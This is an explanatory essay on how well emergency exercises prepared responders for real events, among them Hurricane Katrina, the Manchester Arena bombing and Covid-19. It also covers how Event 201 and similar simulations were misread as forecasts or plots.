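| Search and rescue | Drafted. Crews would take people to the nearest dry ground, and others would move them on | Crews rescued thousands of people this way but left many without food, water or transport for days |
| Medical care for survivors | Drafted, and revised the week before landfall | Staff assessed people at temporary medical centres like those in the plan |
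| Food and water | Participants considered the distribution plan complete | The Louisiana National Guard used lessons from the exercise |
| Shelters | Drafted | No level of government arranged the extra shelters |
| Buses | "Less than 10% done" in July 2005, with a hurried draft two days before landfall | No level of government arranged enough buses |
| Flooded hospitals and nursing homes | Participants foresaw the problem but did not solve it | Officials still had no finished plan on the morning of landfall |

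Participants also drafted sections on temporary housing, schools and debris. IEM was due to combine all this into one plan and check whether the resources existed to carry it out, but this phase had not begun, and nobody had trained with the draft.

Officials recognised that Katrina resembled Pam. Michael Brown, FEMA's director, recalled that the Pam book was "flying everywhere". FEMA placed IEM's planners in the emergency centres to remind officials what they had agreed, much like the hint that helped Gick and Holyoak's students. About a day before landfall, staff at the national coordination centre searched the plan overnight and found federal tasks that nobody had yet dealt with.

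A timetable that participants drew up in July 2005 called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before landfall. Wayne Fairley, a FEMA official, told the hearing that responsibility for providing them was clear: first the city, then the state, with FEMA supplying whatever they lacked. But the city's emergency chief had already told the July workshop that he did not have enough qualified drivers.

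The Senate's full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, concludes that officials used some of Pam's ideas successfully but ignored or inadequately applied many of its warnings. The House Select Committee treats the exercise as evidence that all levels of government recognised the danger. Beriwal estimated that people used about 75% of Pam's innovations in Katrina, though she admitted that her count was unscientific. Even if that is right, the count gives a useful form for sorting patients the same weight as the buses.

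### The Manchester Arena attack

The second case went better. In Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise on 22 March 2017, 108 health staff, mostly commanders, dealt with about 400 invented casualties from two simultaneous incidents. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance services and hospitals handled 187 simulated casualties in real time from a fictional suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport. Both exercises used a new draft plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

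Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff who had responded to this attack or to two attacks in London that year. Of the 86 who replied, 79 had responded in Manchester and 36 had taken part in a recent exercise. The researchers also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders, including 13 who had attended Elsa, Socrates or both.

Twenty-four of the 28 survey respondents who had attended Socrates said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. Elsa was a tabletop exercise mainly for commanders, and most respondents had hands-on roles, so this doesn't show that tabletops are less useful. Three of the five who credited Elsa had also attended Socrates.

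One interviewee said that ambulance controllers did not have to phone hospitals to ask how many patients they could take, because the hospitals already knew. Another said that managers would not have chosen the draft plan that night without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. Staff had used the two months between the exercise and the attack to fix a problem with blood supplies. One interviewee had learned to keep operating-theatre space free for head injuries, and believed this saved lives.

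Several people stressed that the exercises were fresh in their minds. One panicked for a couple of minutes, then found an action card with instructions and used the training. That person did not know whether they would have done the same six months after the exercise.

The survey's comparison of people who had and had not attended an exercise is weaker evidence that the exercises helped. Those who had attended felt that their training had prepared them better, with an average rating of 3.61 against 3.06. This was the only significant difference among the 18 aspects of the response that Skryabina and colleagues compared, although chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The two groups rated their own performance almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94. The exercises could still have helped even those who missed them, because they worked that night beside colleagues who had attended.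 One interviewee recalled other doctors saying they were glad to have someone there who knew what to do.

None of this can show whether patients did better. People who rehearse for a bombing and then cope well with one will naturally credit the rehearsal, but they can't know how they would have coped without it. People who valued the exercises may also have been more willing to answer a survey about them. Skryabina and colleagues acknowledge the self-reporting and the possible selection bias, yet call their results "strong objective evidence", which seems too generous. Three of the five researchers had worked in the government department that ran the exercises, though not on the teams that delivered them.

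The study's evidence about the casualty plan is the most convincing, because a decision to use a particular plan leaves records that other people can check, unlike a feeling of being well prepared. However, the study cannot show how many lives the decision saved.

### How often anyone checks

Few researchers have had the chance to compare an exercise with a real emergency. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, ten of which evaluated a single exercise. Prashanth and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of tabletop exercises for mass-casualty incidents. The table shows counts of what the studies measured and includes RAND's exercises for comparison.

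| Source | Covers | Measured performance in a real event | Asked participants for their own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dausey and colleagues | 31 exercises | 0 | 31 |
| Chambers and colleagues | 15 studies | 0 | 12 |
| Prashanth and colleagues | 13 studies | 1 | 10 |

The rows overlap, since RAND's paper is one of the 15 studies in the second row. Chambers and colleagues were searching for advice on how to design exercises, which partly explains their count of zero. They do, however, describe the effect of exercises on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research.

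The ten studies in the third row asked for reactions such as satisfaction or perceived usefulness. Seven of the 13 used satisfaction ratings and five measured confidence. Ten measured learning, often with a knowledge test. Eight scored people's performance during the exercise, which is better evidence than a satisfaction form but doesn't show how they would perform in a real emergency.

The Manchester study is the only one in the review that covers a real event, and it measured performance only through what staff reported. Most of the benefits they described came from Socrates, an exercise that was not a tabletop, so the review's best evidence that tabletops help in a real emergency is largely about a different kind of exercise.

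This lack of evidence doesn't show that exercises fail. Bombings are too rare and too different from one another to compare easily. Hurricanes might be a better subject because they return to the same coasts. Researchers could record which hospitals had held an exercise in the previous year, then compare how quickly hospitals with and without one moved patients or restored power after the next storm. Well-run hospitals probably hold more exercises, so researchers would have to adjust for that or assign the exercises at random.

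Nearly all the departments in RAND's 31 exercises struggled with the same problems whatever the disease, which is reassuring about the use of invented details. Sixteen of the exercises concerned smallpox, which no longer occurs naturally, and three used a novel or hypothetical disease. The problems would also matter in an influenza pandemic. Many departments could not quickly contact doctors outside hospitals, and in a few places the police were surprised to learn that transporting laboratory samples was their job. One participant had tents and beds for extra patients but no "pop-up people to staff them".

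### Bad scenarios and ignored lessons

When an emergency goes badly after an exercise, the notes from the exercise help show whether the scenario was at fault or officials failed to act on what the exercise revealed. If a problem from the emergency is missing from the notes, the organisers may need a different scenario or a wider scope. Greater realism would probably not have helped with a problem that was recorded but never dealt with.

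Pam had some failures of the first kind. FEMA considered the state's original 14-topic proposal too expensive, so the state cut six topics, including evacuation before the storm. Officials believed that existing plans covered evacuation, although a FEMA study in 2002 had found that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport. The exercise still included some discussion of the period before landfall, but it concentrated on what came after.

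The scenario also left out levee breaches. President Bush said three days after Katrina that he didn't think anyone had anticipated them, but Fairley testified that planners had always known the levees might break or overflow. The omission probably mattered little for rescue planning, since people stranded by deep water need boats and shelter however the water got in.

The shortage of buses came from a failure to act on the exercise, whose participants had identified the problem, estimated how many buses they needed and written down when to have them ready. They had little time left to arrange the buses, partly because FEMA had postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 for lack of $15,000 in travel expenses, and the transport workshop did not take place until July 2005. The FEMA director, the governor and the mayor had not taken part in the original exercise. Mark Wallace, who helped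 design it, told Senate investigators that if they had, the participants could have reached binding agreements.

RAND's researchers found the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Health departments often rediscovered gaps they already knew about from earlier exercises or real emergencies, and explained that they lacked the time to fix them or did not know how. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies* (Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar obstacles from interviews with 23 Iranian health managers. The interviewees say that managers leave and take their knowledge with them, organisations treat drills as a performance, and nobody writes a plan to correct the faults. They also mention weak scenario design, but most of the obstacles they describe concern management, money and coordination. They had designed and run exercises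 themselves, so they may have noticed other people's failings more readily than flaws in their own scenarios.

Manchester may have done better than Louisiana because its hospital staff could fix many of their problems within their own departments. In Louisiana, getting 600 buses and 1,200 drivers into place required the city, the state and FEMA to act together before the storm arrived. Time alone does not explain the difference, since Manchester's hospitals had two months to act on what they learned and Louisiana had thirteen.

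## British pandemic planning before and after Covid-19

In the decade before Covid-19, influenza was the only disease for which British officials held pandemic-scale exercises. The choice was reasonable, since experts throughout the Western world considered an influenza pandemic the greatest large-scale threat to health. The scenario misled planners because they came to treat this one plausible example as representative of every pandemic, including the coronavirus pandemic of 2020.

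### Two scenarios for every disease

The British government assesses the main emergencies that could strike the country and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each. *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch, 2021) quotes the explanation that the government's scientific advisers gave Parliament in 2010. Planners exclude disasters so improbable that preparing for them would waste resources, then describe the worst that might realistically happen. They reason that if they can cope with that, they can probably cope with anything milder.

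Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, explains in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that each scenario had to be likely enough to include and typical enough to represent a whole group of risks. For infectious diseases, officials used only two scenarios: an influenza pandemic and a much smaller outbreak of a new disease.

| Year of assessment | Influenza pandemic: people ill | Influenza pandemic: deaths | New disease: people ill | New disease: deaths |
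|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Half the population | 750,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 30 million | 750,000 | 2,000–10,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 32.8 million | 820,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

In the 2016 and 2019 scenarios, influenza deaths are exactly 2.5% of the people who fall ill. The government's 2011 influenza strategy has the same two assumptions, that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die without effective treatment. The figure of 820,000 deaths was therefore calculated from these planning assumptions and was not a forecast.

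The health department based its new-disease scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which was caused by a coronavirus and produced one confirmed case in the UK. Its expert committee had called another such outbreak likely, but warned that it could not estimate the impact. Covid-19 has killed more than 230,000 people in the UK, according to Markson's *Government was 'too focused on whether Covid worst case scenario would happen'* (2023). That is over a thousand times the 200 deaths in the new-disease scenario, but less than a third of the deaths in the influenza scenario.

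The two scenarios also made different assumptions about the response. The influenza figures left out the effect of countermeasures because officials thought it too hard to predict. For the new disease, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Anyone planning from both scenarios would have concluded that Britain could stop a small outbreak but would have to endure a large one.

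The 2011 strategy, the only national plan for a pandemic, made the same assumption. It held that Britain would almost certainly be unable to contain a new virus. It called for healthy people to carry on with normal life as far as possible, and kept legal restrictions as a last resort. It aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Hallett writes that people who called Britain well prepared meant that it should be able to manage deaths on this scale, not that it could prevent them.

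### Exercise Cygnus

From 18 to 20 October 2016, more than 950 people from national and local government, the health service and six prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) describes an imaginary outbreak of H2N2 influenza that begins in June and is declared a pandemic in late September. Between 25% and 40% of people fall ill, and about 1.5% of British patients die. Participants had to plan for 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

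Participants worked from their usual offices and reported to four simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee. Mock journalists rang press officers and wrote stories from their answers. The scenario started in the seventh week of Britain's response, when the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. This let participants practise for the peak of the pandemic, but not for stopping the virus early.

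Public Health England concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that the care system could support them. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Participants had also made decisions about mass burials and rationing treatment without considering how the public might react.

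The report lists 22 lessons, which Hallett also calls recommendations. According to her report, 14 of them were still incomplete for the UK as a whole in June 2020, so eight were complete. That was about three months after the first lockdown began, so presumably no more than eight were complete when the virus arrived. In Scotland, 14 were complete and eight were incomplete when Covid-19 struck.

Ministers discussed pandemic planning in February 2017 and agreed that officials should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and using more radical measures to slow transmission, all of which would have been useful in 2020. But the board that officials set up the next month to follow up Cygnus left them out of its work plan. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, as civil servants moved to preparing for a possible no-deal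 exit from the European Union. Hallett concludes that it would have finished its work late even without that interruption.

### The coronavirus exercise

In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, English health officials held Exercise Alice to rehearse their response to MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease that had caused an outbreak in South Korea the year before. The scenario began with three hospital patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts.

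Participants learned that South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people. They debated whether Britain should ask people exposed to the virus to stay at home or compel them to isolate, perhaps in hotels. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to increase testing capacity, a briefing on South Korea's response, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation.

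The health department did not assign these actions to anyone. Its most senior civil servant, Christopher Wormald, told the Inquiry that staff had partly carried out some of them. The department never produced the briefing on South Korea or the plan for quarantine. By September 2016 it had also paused a separate study of quarantine in East Asia to free staff for other work.

Some of these lessons dated back to Exercise Shipshape, which officials held in June 2003 during the SARS epidemic. It pointed to the need for contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and a strategy for care homes.

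Alice was about stopping a coronavirus that had reached a few dozen people, while Cygnus was about coping with a virus that might infect half the country. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered the two together and asked how Britain might stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic. A meeting to compare the two exercises, as Gick and Holyoak's students compared their two stories, would have taken little effort and might have led someone to ask that question.

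Few people outside central government could have made the comparison. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, first heard of Alice in autumn 2022, through the Inquiry. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed councils' planning.

### What was missing in 2020

Some of the gaps that mattered in 2020 had come up in an exercise, and others had not. The table draws on Hallett's account.

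| Need | Had an exercise raised it? | State of preparation when Covid-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency legislation | Yes, Cygnus | Officials had drafted a bill |
| Managing very large numbers of deaths | Yes, Cygnus | Some work complete |
| Extra capacity in social care | Yes, Cygnus | Incomplete |
| Quarantine for large numbers of people | Yes, Alice, though for a smaller outbreak | No system |
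| Mass testing and contact tracing | Alice covered increasing test capacity, but no exercise tried either on a pandemic scale | No system that officials could scale up |
| Lockdown | No | No national plan |

Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England until August 2020, told the Inquiry that his agency had never planned to carry out mass testing or tracing. For a dangerous new disease, it expected to deal with a few hundred people. In January 2017, modelling advisers had discussed how a shortage of laboratory capacity might affect diagnosis in a pandemic, but Selbie said nobody arranged extra capacity before Covid-19.

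The Inquiry returned to the subject in *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026). According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news summary of its findings, Britain had a reliable test in January 2020, but widespread community testing had temporarily stopped by March because the country lacked coordinated laboratory capacity. Policymakers therefore had little data on how fast the virus was spreading.

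Hallett concludes that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic". She accepts that influenza was the greatest risk and still is, but she criticises officials for leaving a pandemic-scale coronavirus outbreak out of their planning when SARS and MERS had made one foreseeable.

Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the Inquiry that choosing the wrong virus was a smaller mistake than assuming that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading. Hancock has an interest in blaming a policy that predates his appointment, but his argument is good. Planners who believe they cannot slow an epidemic have little reason to build laboratories for mass testing, whichever virus they expect. The choice of virus still mattered. Officials assumed that contact tracing would work against a coronavirus, but their scenario involved so few patients that they saw no need for a large system.

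An influenza exercise had revealed the lack of preparation in social care more than three years before the pandemic, so the wrong choice of scenario cannot explain it. Ford (2026), in *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry*, reports that the Inquiry later found that poor planning in local government contributed to the pandemic's devastating impact on adult social care. A coronavirus scenario might have led officials to plan for quarantine, but it would not by itself have made them finish the work on care homes.

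Hallett thinks exercises are worth running, although reviews have found little direct evidence of their effect. She acknowledges that they are expensive and difficult to design, can distract ministers from more urgent business, and may prepare for an emergency that never comes. But she recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering the period from the first cases through repeated waves over several years. A red team of outside experts would challenge the plans for each exercise by asking "what if" questions that officials had missed.

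She concludes that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had had such a system in 2019 and properly acted on past exercises. That seems right about social care and quarantine, although acting on exercises is harder than setting up such a system.

### Planning from one worst case

When Covid-19 appeared, the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) adapted the existing influenza scenario. In its new reasonable worst case, the virus infected 80% of the population in about nine weeks and killed 1% of those infected, causing around 520,000 extra deaths within three months. Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that SAGE's main mistake in early 2020 was relying too heavily on this one set of assumptions.

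SAGE's advisers assumed that no vaccine or effective treatment would arrive in time, that contact tracing would stop being useful once the virus spread widely, and that restrictions could last 13 to 17 weeks. On these assumptions, if Britain suppressed the virus almost completely in the spring, most people could still catch it when the restrictions ended, and it would return at full strength in the autumn, when hospitals are busier. Milder restrictions would let more people catch it over the summer, and their immunity would prevent a second wave.

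Under those assumptions, it made sense to advise against the strongest restrictions, as SAGE did between 5 and 16 March. But if a vaccine arrived or contact tracing improved, strong restrictions would save many people who would otherwise have caught the virus in the meantime. Planning for the worst case therefore did not prepare Britain for a milder one, which called for a different strategy.

On 16 March, researchers at Imperial College London proposed suppressing the virus by closing schools repeatedly until a vaccine became available. SAGE recommended closing schools two days later, and a national lockdown began on 23 March. Later modelling put total infections in England at 20,000 to 28,000 by 2 March and 1.9 to 2.3 million by 23 March.

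The worst case also included two assumptions that were too optimistic and made it seem safe to wait. SAGE assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at first, although a study in *The Lancet* had already estimated 2.7 and researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had estimated 4.7 to 6.6. SAGE also expected surveillance to reveal an epidemic nine to 11 weeks before the peak.

Birch found the same problem that September, when ministers had agreed a new worst-case scenario that assumed the government would act in time. In it, unspecified measures stopped infections from rising in the middle of the month. The real measures did not achieve this, and infections rose until the government announced another lockdown at the end of October.

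A defender of SAGE's first strategy could say that a terrible second wave did come. The official death toll rose from 41,650 on 1 September 2020 to 124,288 on 1 March 2021. Birch replies that even this wave infected far too few people to prevent another, so the wave SAGE had been willing to accept in the summer would have been much larger. The reply is strong, but it depends on an epidemic that never happened. Birch also worked from published minutes, papers and testimony, which show more clearly what scientists advised than what ministers would have done with different advice.

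### An unlikely 820,000 deaths

According to Markson, Mark Sedwill, who headed the civil service in early 2020, told the Inquiry that ministers' decisions in late January and early February depended on how likely the reasonable worst case was. The worst case was then 820,000 deaths, the same as in the 2019 influenza scenario. The chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, put its probability at about one in ten, and by the end of February had raised this to about one in five.

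Ministers heard that the worst case was very unlikely, and on 6 February the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told the cabinet that it was important to "remain measured". But a one-in-ten chance of 820,000 deaths is alarming, because it amounts to 82,000 deaths on average even if every other outcome involves none. Many outcomes between those extremes were also possible, and Hallett asked Sedwill why nobody had concentrated on one of them, such as 500,000 deaths.

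Sedwill agreed, and said that ministers would have thought differently if they had heard that a quarter of the worst-case toll was significantly more likely. A quarter of 820,000 is 205,000, fairly close to the actual toll. Sedwill was speaking with hindsight, and his account puts much of the responsibility on the scientists' briefings. However, according to the minutes of a meeting on 29 January, Whitty said that either China would contain the virus or it would spread and cause a pandemic in the UK.

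Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu in 2010, worried that people would read a reasonable worst case as a prediction. Ministers in 2020 seem instead to have understood that 820,000 deaths were unlikely, but to have given too little thought to less extreme outcomes that would still be disastrous.

### A range of scenarios, and the case against it

Sedwill, Birch and Hallett all want governments to consider a range of scenarios, as some companies do when they test their strategies. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended this to the government in 2021. Birch wants planners to look for policies that give acceptable results in many different scenarios, and advisers to warn ministers when a recommendation could lead to serious regret. He would use a scenario that is pessimistic in every respect only for narrower questions, such as how much protective equipment to order.

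Birch accepts that no policy can be safe against every surprise. Suppressing the virus would prove the right choice if a vaccine arrived, but if a more dangerous variant emerged, it might have been better for more people to have become immune already. Someone has to choose which surprises to plan for, and Birch wants advisers to tell ministers which ones they have left out.

The officials who wrote the old scenarios have a reasonable defence. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything. Her unit did not have enough staff to develop several pandemic scenarios. Instead, it used risk assessments to decide what capabilities the country needed, and planned to adapt those capabilities quickly in an emergency. The 2011 strategy likewise said its plans could be adapted to diseases such as SARS, and warned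 planners not to prepare only for the reasonable worst case.

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser in 2020, also thought it impossible to have a specific response ready for every disease. Whitty said it was sensible to have a plan for when every attempt to stop a virus has failed, though he partly agreed that officials had given too little thought to stopping one. Preparations for leaving the European Union took staff away from pandemic planning, but they may also have helped the response to Covid-19. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, said they had added about 15,000 staff whom the government could redeploy.

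Hammond's point about cost is a good argument against writing dozens of scenarios but a weak one against adding a coronavirus pandemic to the two officials already had. Her unit could also adapt only existing capabilities, and Britain had no mass testing system to adapt. Her defence works better against critics who think a longer list of scenarios would have been enough, because officials would still have needed money and staff to build testing laboratories.

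### Exercise Pegasus and the 2026 strategy

In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, which it calls the largest pandemic simulation in British history. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) describes the scenario, in which a new enterovirus emerges from a fictional island. Most real enteroviruses cause mild illness, but some can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Using an invented island avoids offending a real country, as Strategic Command's use of zombies did.

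Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and representatives of local emergency planners. The three main exercise days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the emergence of the virus, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the damage once it had spread. Participants practised the early stages that Cygnus had skipped.

Pegasus still used a single disease. The department expects its lessons to apply to other diseases and other routes of transmission, much as officials before Covid-19 thought that a country ready for influenza was "ready for anything". That expectation is more plausible this time because officials also rehearsed containment and say they are planning for a range of diseases. But a real respiratory virus could expose problems that the exercise's enterovirus did not.

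On 25 March 2026 the UK government replaced its 2011 influenza strategy with the *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which commits all four nations to building capabilities for future pandemics, with improvements in England by 2030. Early findings from Pegasus informed the strategy. The UK Health Security Agency will create services to manage large-scale testing and contact tracing, and will stockpile chemicals and equipment for testing, according to the government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*.

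The full report on Pegasus is due in winter 2026, and there was no sign of it by 6 December. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. The live exercise ended on 5 November 2025, so that timetable would have required a report by early February 2026.

The government's explanation is that Pegasus was not over. Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025) records a minister saying that the report would also cover a fourth phase, on recovery. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026) records that the government planned to hold this phase in the summer. If it did, the three months had probably still run out by December. Councils and care providers in particular have reason to want the report soon. The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another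 organisation had gone to court for it.

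## Event 201 and other exercises mistaken for forecasts or plots

Event 201, a tabletop exercise held in New York on 18 October 2019, simulated a fictional coronavirus pandemic about two months before doctors identified the first known cases of Covid-19. By late January 2020 people were sharing the exercise online as a forecast, and some soon concluded that it was a plan for the real pandemic.

### The exercise

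The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research centre in Baltimore, ran Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Another grant-maker, the Open Philanthropy Project, funded it. According to the Center's *Event 201*, the name refers to the roughly 200 epidemics that occur each year and the idea that one more would eventually become a severe pandemic.

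In Event 201, fifteen players spent three and a half hours working out a response to a simulated pandemic, each in a professional role they held or had once held. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019) lists the head of China's disease control agency, a former deputy director of the CIA, and executives from Lufthansa, Marriott and Johnson & Johnson. The centre announced the exercise in August, invited an audience of nearly 130, and streamed the briefings and mock news bulletins live. Two days after the exercise, a blog, Avian Flu Diary (2019), reproduced the scenario, so a copy survives from before the COVID-19 pandemic.

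The organisers modelled their virus largely on SARS but made it easier to catch from people with mild symptoms. It passes from bats to pigs to farm workers in Brazil, spreads through South America's largest cities, and reaches Portugal, the United States and China by air. Cases double every week at first, and there is no prospect of a vaccine within a year. The scenario ends after 18 months with 65 million people dead.

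That number came from the organisers' model, and they had invented its inputs. They did claim that a severe pandemic was only a matter of time in the real world, and that governments could not manage one without help from business. In Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*, Ryan Morhard of the World Economic Forum said he had worried that leaders were not taking the threat seriously.

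On 17 January 2020 the three organisations published seven recommendations. They wanted governments to plan how to use companies' logistics and communications in a pandemic, enlarge international stockpiles of medicines, keep travel and trade moving, and pay for more capacity to make vaccines, treatments and tests. They asked businesses to press for better preparation and international bodies to limit the economic damage. Finally, they recommended developing ways to fight misinformation and asked media companies to make sure that "false messages are suppressed". A reader who already distrusted the organisers could easily take that as a plan for censorship.

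The real epidemic had begun by then, so Event 201 had little chance to improve anyone's preparations. It was one of dozens of simulations and evaluations over two decades. Scientific American found that together they had anticipated leaky travel bans, equipment shortages, misinformation and a scramble for vaccines, but not the shortage of diagnostic tests or leaders who rejected their own health experts' advice. Kelly Wroblewski, who works with American public health laboratories and had taken part in another exercise in 2019, said these simulations often overlooked testing.

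### From "predicted" to "planned"

On 24 January 2020, the conspiracy website InfoWars ran a headline claiming that the Gates Foundation and others had "predicted up to 65 million deaths via coronavirus". As FactCheck.org explains in *New Coronavirus Wasn’t ‘Predicted’ In Simulation* (2020), the headline exploited the ambiguity of "coronavirus", which is the name of a whole family of viruses. Readers who had learned the word that week would naturally assume that the exercise and the news were about the same virus.

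InfoWars also supplied a motive by saying that the foundation had funded a group that owned a patent on the virus and was paying for research on a vaccine. The patent belonged to the Pirbright Institute, a British centre for livestock diseases, and covered a weakened virus for vaccinating chickens. The foundation had funded Pirbright, but not for that work.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied the same day in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), writing of its scenario that "we explicitly stated that it was not a prediction". It added that it was not now predicting 65 million deaths from the new virus, and that the inputs for its fictional virus were not similar to those for the real one.

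People who weren't alleging a plot also mistook the exercise for a forecast. The Daily Mail reported that experts had "predicted" 65 million deaths in a year and later corrected its article, according to Snopes' *Did Health Experts 'Predict' New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* (2020). Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* said a panel of experts had given "an estimate" of 65 million, though it considered the figure far too high. Even Full Fact's *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) attributes the estimate to the participants, who had received it as part of the fictional scenario.

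The Post Millennial, a Canadian news site, went further and treated the supposed forecast as suspiciously accurate. It compared the scenario with the pandemic detail by detail and found it "most disturbing" that the scenario ruled out a vaccine in the first year. It also said Johns Hopkins had "quietly" released its statement, which made the denial sound furtive.

Gerts, Shelley and colleagues (2020) at Los Alamos National Laboratory tracked the change on Twitter in *"Thought I'd Share First" and Other Conspiracy Theory Tweets*. They started with about 120 million tweets from 21 January to 8 May 2020 and trained a program to pick out four conspiracy theories, one of them about Bill Gates. Early in the year, the prominent words in one strand of the Gates tweets included "predicted", "simulation" and "kill_65m". By April they included the names of Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known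 infectious disease scientist, and Rashid Buttar, a doctor who said the virus was manufactured to hurt the economy. A second strand moved from Pirbright's patent to vaccines.

The study is better evidence of what people discussed than of what they believed, because Gerts and colleagues deliberately counted tweets that corrected a theory along with those that promoted it. The program was also fairly poor at recognising the Gates theory. Of the tweets it flagged in testing, people had labelled only 56% as misinformation.

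By December 2021 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., later the US health secretary, was saying that Event 201 showed officials already knew about the pandemic, according to Science Feedback's *Event 201 isn’t evidence that authorities knew or planned the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). Lead Stories' *Pandemic Simulation Does NOT Prove Bill Gates Had Advance Knowledge* (2023) examined a video that went further, claiming that global elites had engineered the virus and released it to frighten the public into submission.

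It is hard to tell how much Event 201 contributed to such beliefs. A Pew Research Center survey, cited in *#EpiTwitter* (2024), found that nearly 25% of respondents believed powerful people had probably created Covid-19 intentionally. But Gerts and colleagues note that similar theories had followed Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2015, years before Event 201. Many of the people who cited the exercise would probably have found something else to cite without it.

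### A pandemic set in 2025 and an outbreak in 2022

In October 2017 the same Johns Hopkins centre had published *The SPARS Pandemic, 2025-2028* (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2017), a scenario for training health officials to communicate with the public. It describes a fictional new coronavirus that kills three members of a church in St Paul, Minnesota, in October 2025. The team chose the years first, then worked out which social trends might matter by then, and settled on a country where people have wide access to information but mostly listen to those who agree with them. Each chapter ends with a communication problem and questions to discuss.

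The SPARS document opens with a disclaimer that the virus, the characters and the government's responses are "entirely fictional", and its preface says the scenario is not intended to predict events. An Instagram video in January 2024 nevertheless presented it as proof that "they already have the pandemic planned", according to Science Feedback's *Johns Hopkins report on the 2025 SPARS pandemic*. The outbreak that the scenario set in St Paul in October 2025 did not happen.

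The third case is a tabletop exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, held with the Munich Security Conference in March 2021. *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, 2021) describes the scenario, in which terrorists release an engineered monkeypox virus in the fictional country of Brinia. By the end, the virus has killed 271 million people. A timeline in the report, which was published in November 2021, dates the attack to 15 May 2022.

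A real monkeypox outbreak began spreading worldwide on 6 May 2022, nine days before the date invented for NTI's exercise. *Using Data From a Short Video Social Media Platform* (Zenone and Caulfield, 2022) examined 864 TikTok videos tagged "monkeypox", collected on 21 May, and found a conspiracy theory in 153 of them. Sixteen of these 153 (10.5%) treated pandemic exercises as proof of a plan. One cited NTI's report and said, "They always tell us what they're going to do next."

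NTI replied that the match was "purely a coincidence". It had picked monkeypox from several options its advisers suggested, partly because the virus differed from the one that causes Covid-19 and would raise different problems. The real strain showed no sign of engineering and had historically killed at most about 1% of those infected, whereas the invented one killed more than 8%.

Far more of the 153 videos relied on other evidence. Fifty-one concerned vaccines, and some cited government orders for smallpox vaccine as a sign of foreknowledge. Twenty-two pointed to a road accident in which laboratory monkeys escaped. If NTI had chosen another virus, most of these videos could have appeared unchanged.

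### Why realistic exercises sometimes match

Designers choose pathogens that experts already fear, since players learn more from a problem they may face. A coronavirus was an obvious choice in 2019, after SARS and MERS, and it let players practise for a disease that spreads through the air and is hard to spot in mild cases. The same properties made coronaviruses likely to cause a real pandemic. Full Fact calls the resemblance between the exercise and the pandemic "neither coincidence nor conspiracy" because they had a common cause.

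A simple calculation shows how often this should happen. Suppose designers hold two exercises a year, or 40 in two decades, each time picking at random from ten known threats, and one of those ten causes a real outbreak. Each exercise has a nine-in-ten chance of featuring a different threat, so the chance that at least one of *n* exercises matches is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Exercises counted | Number | Chance of at least one match |
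|---|---|---|
| In the year before the outbreak | 2 | 19% |
| In the three years before | 6 | 47% |
| In the ten years before | 20 | 88% |

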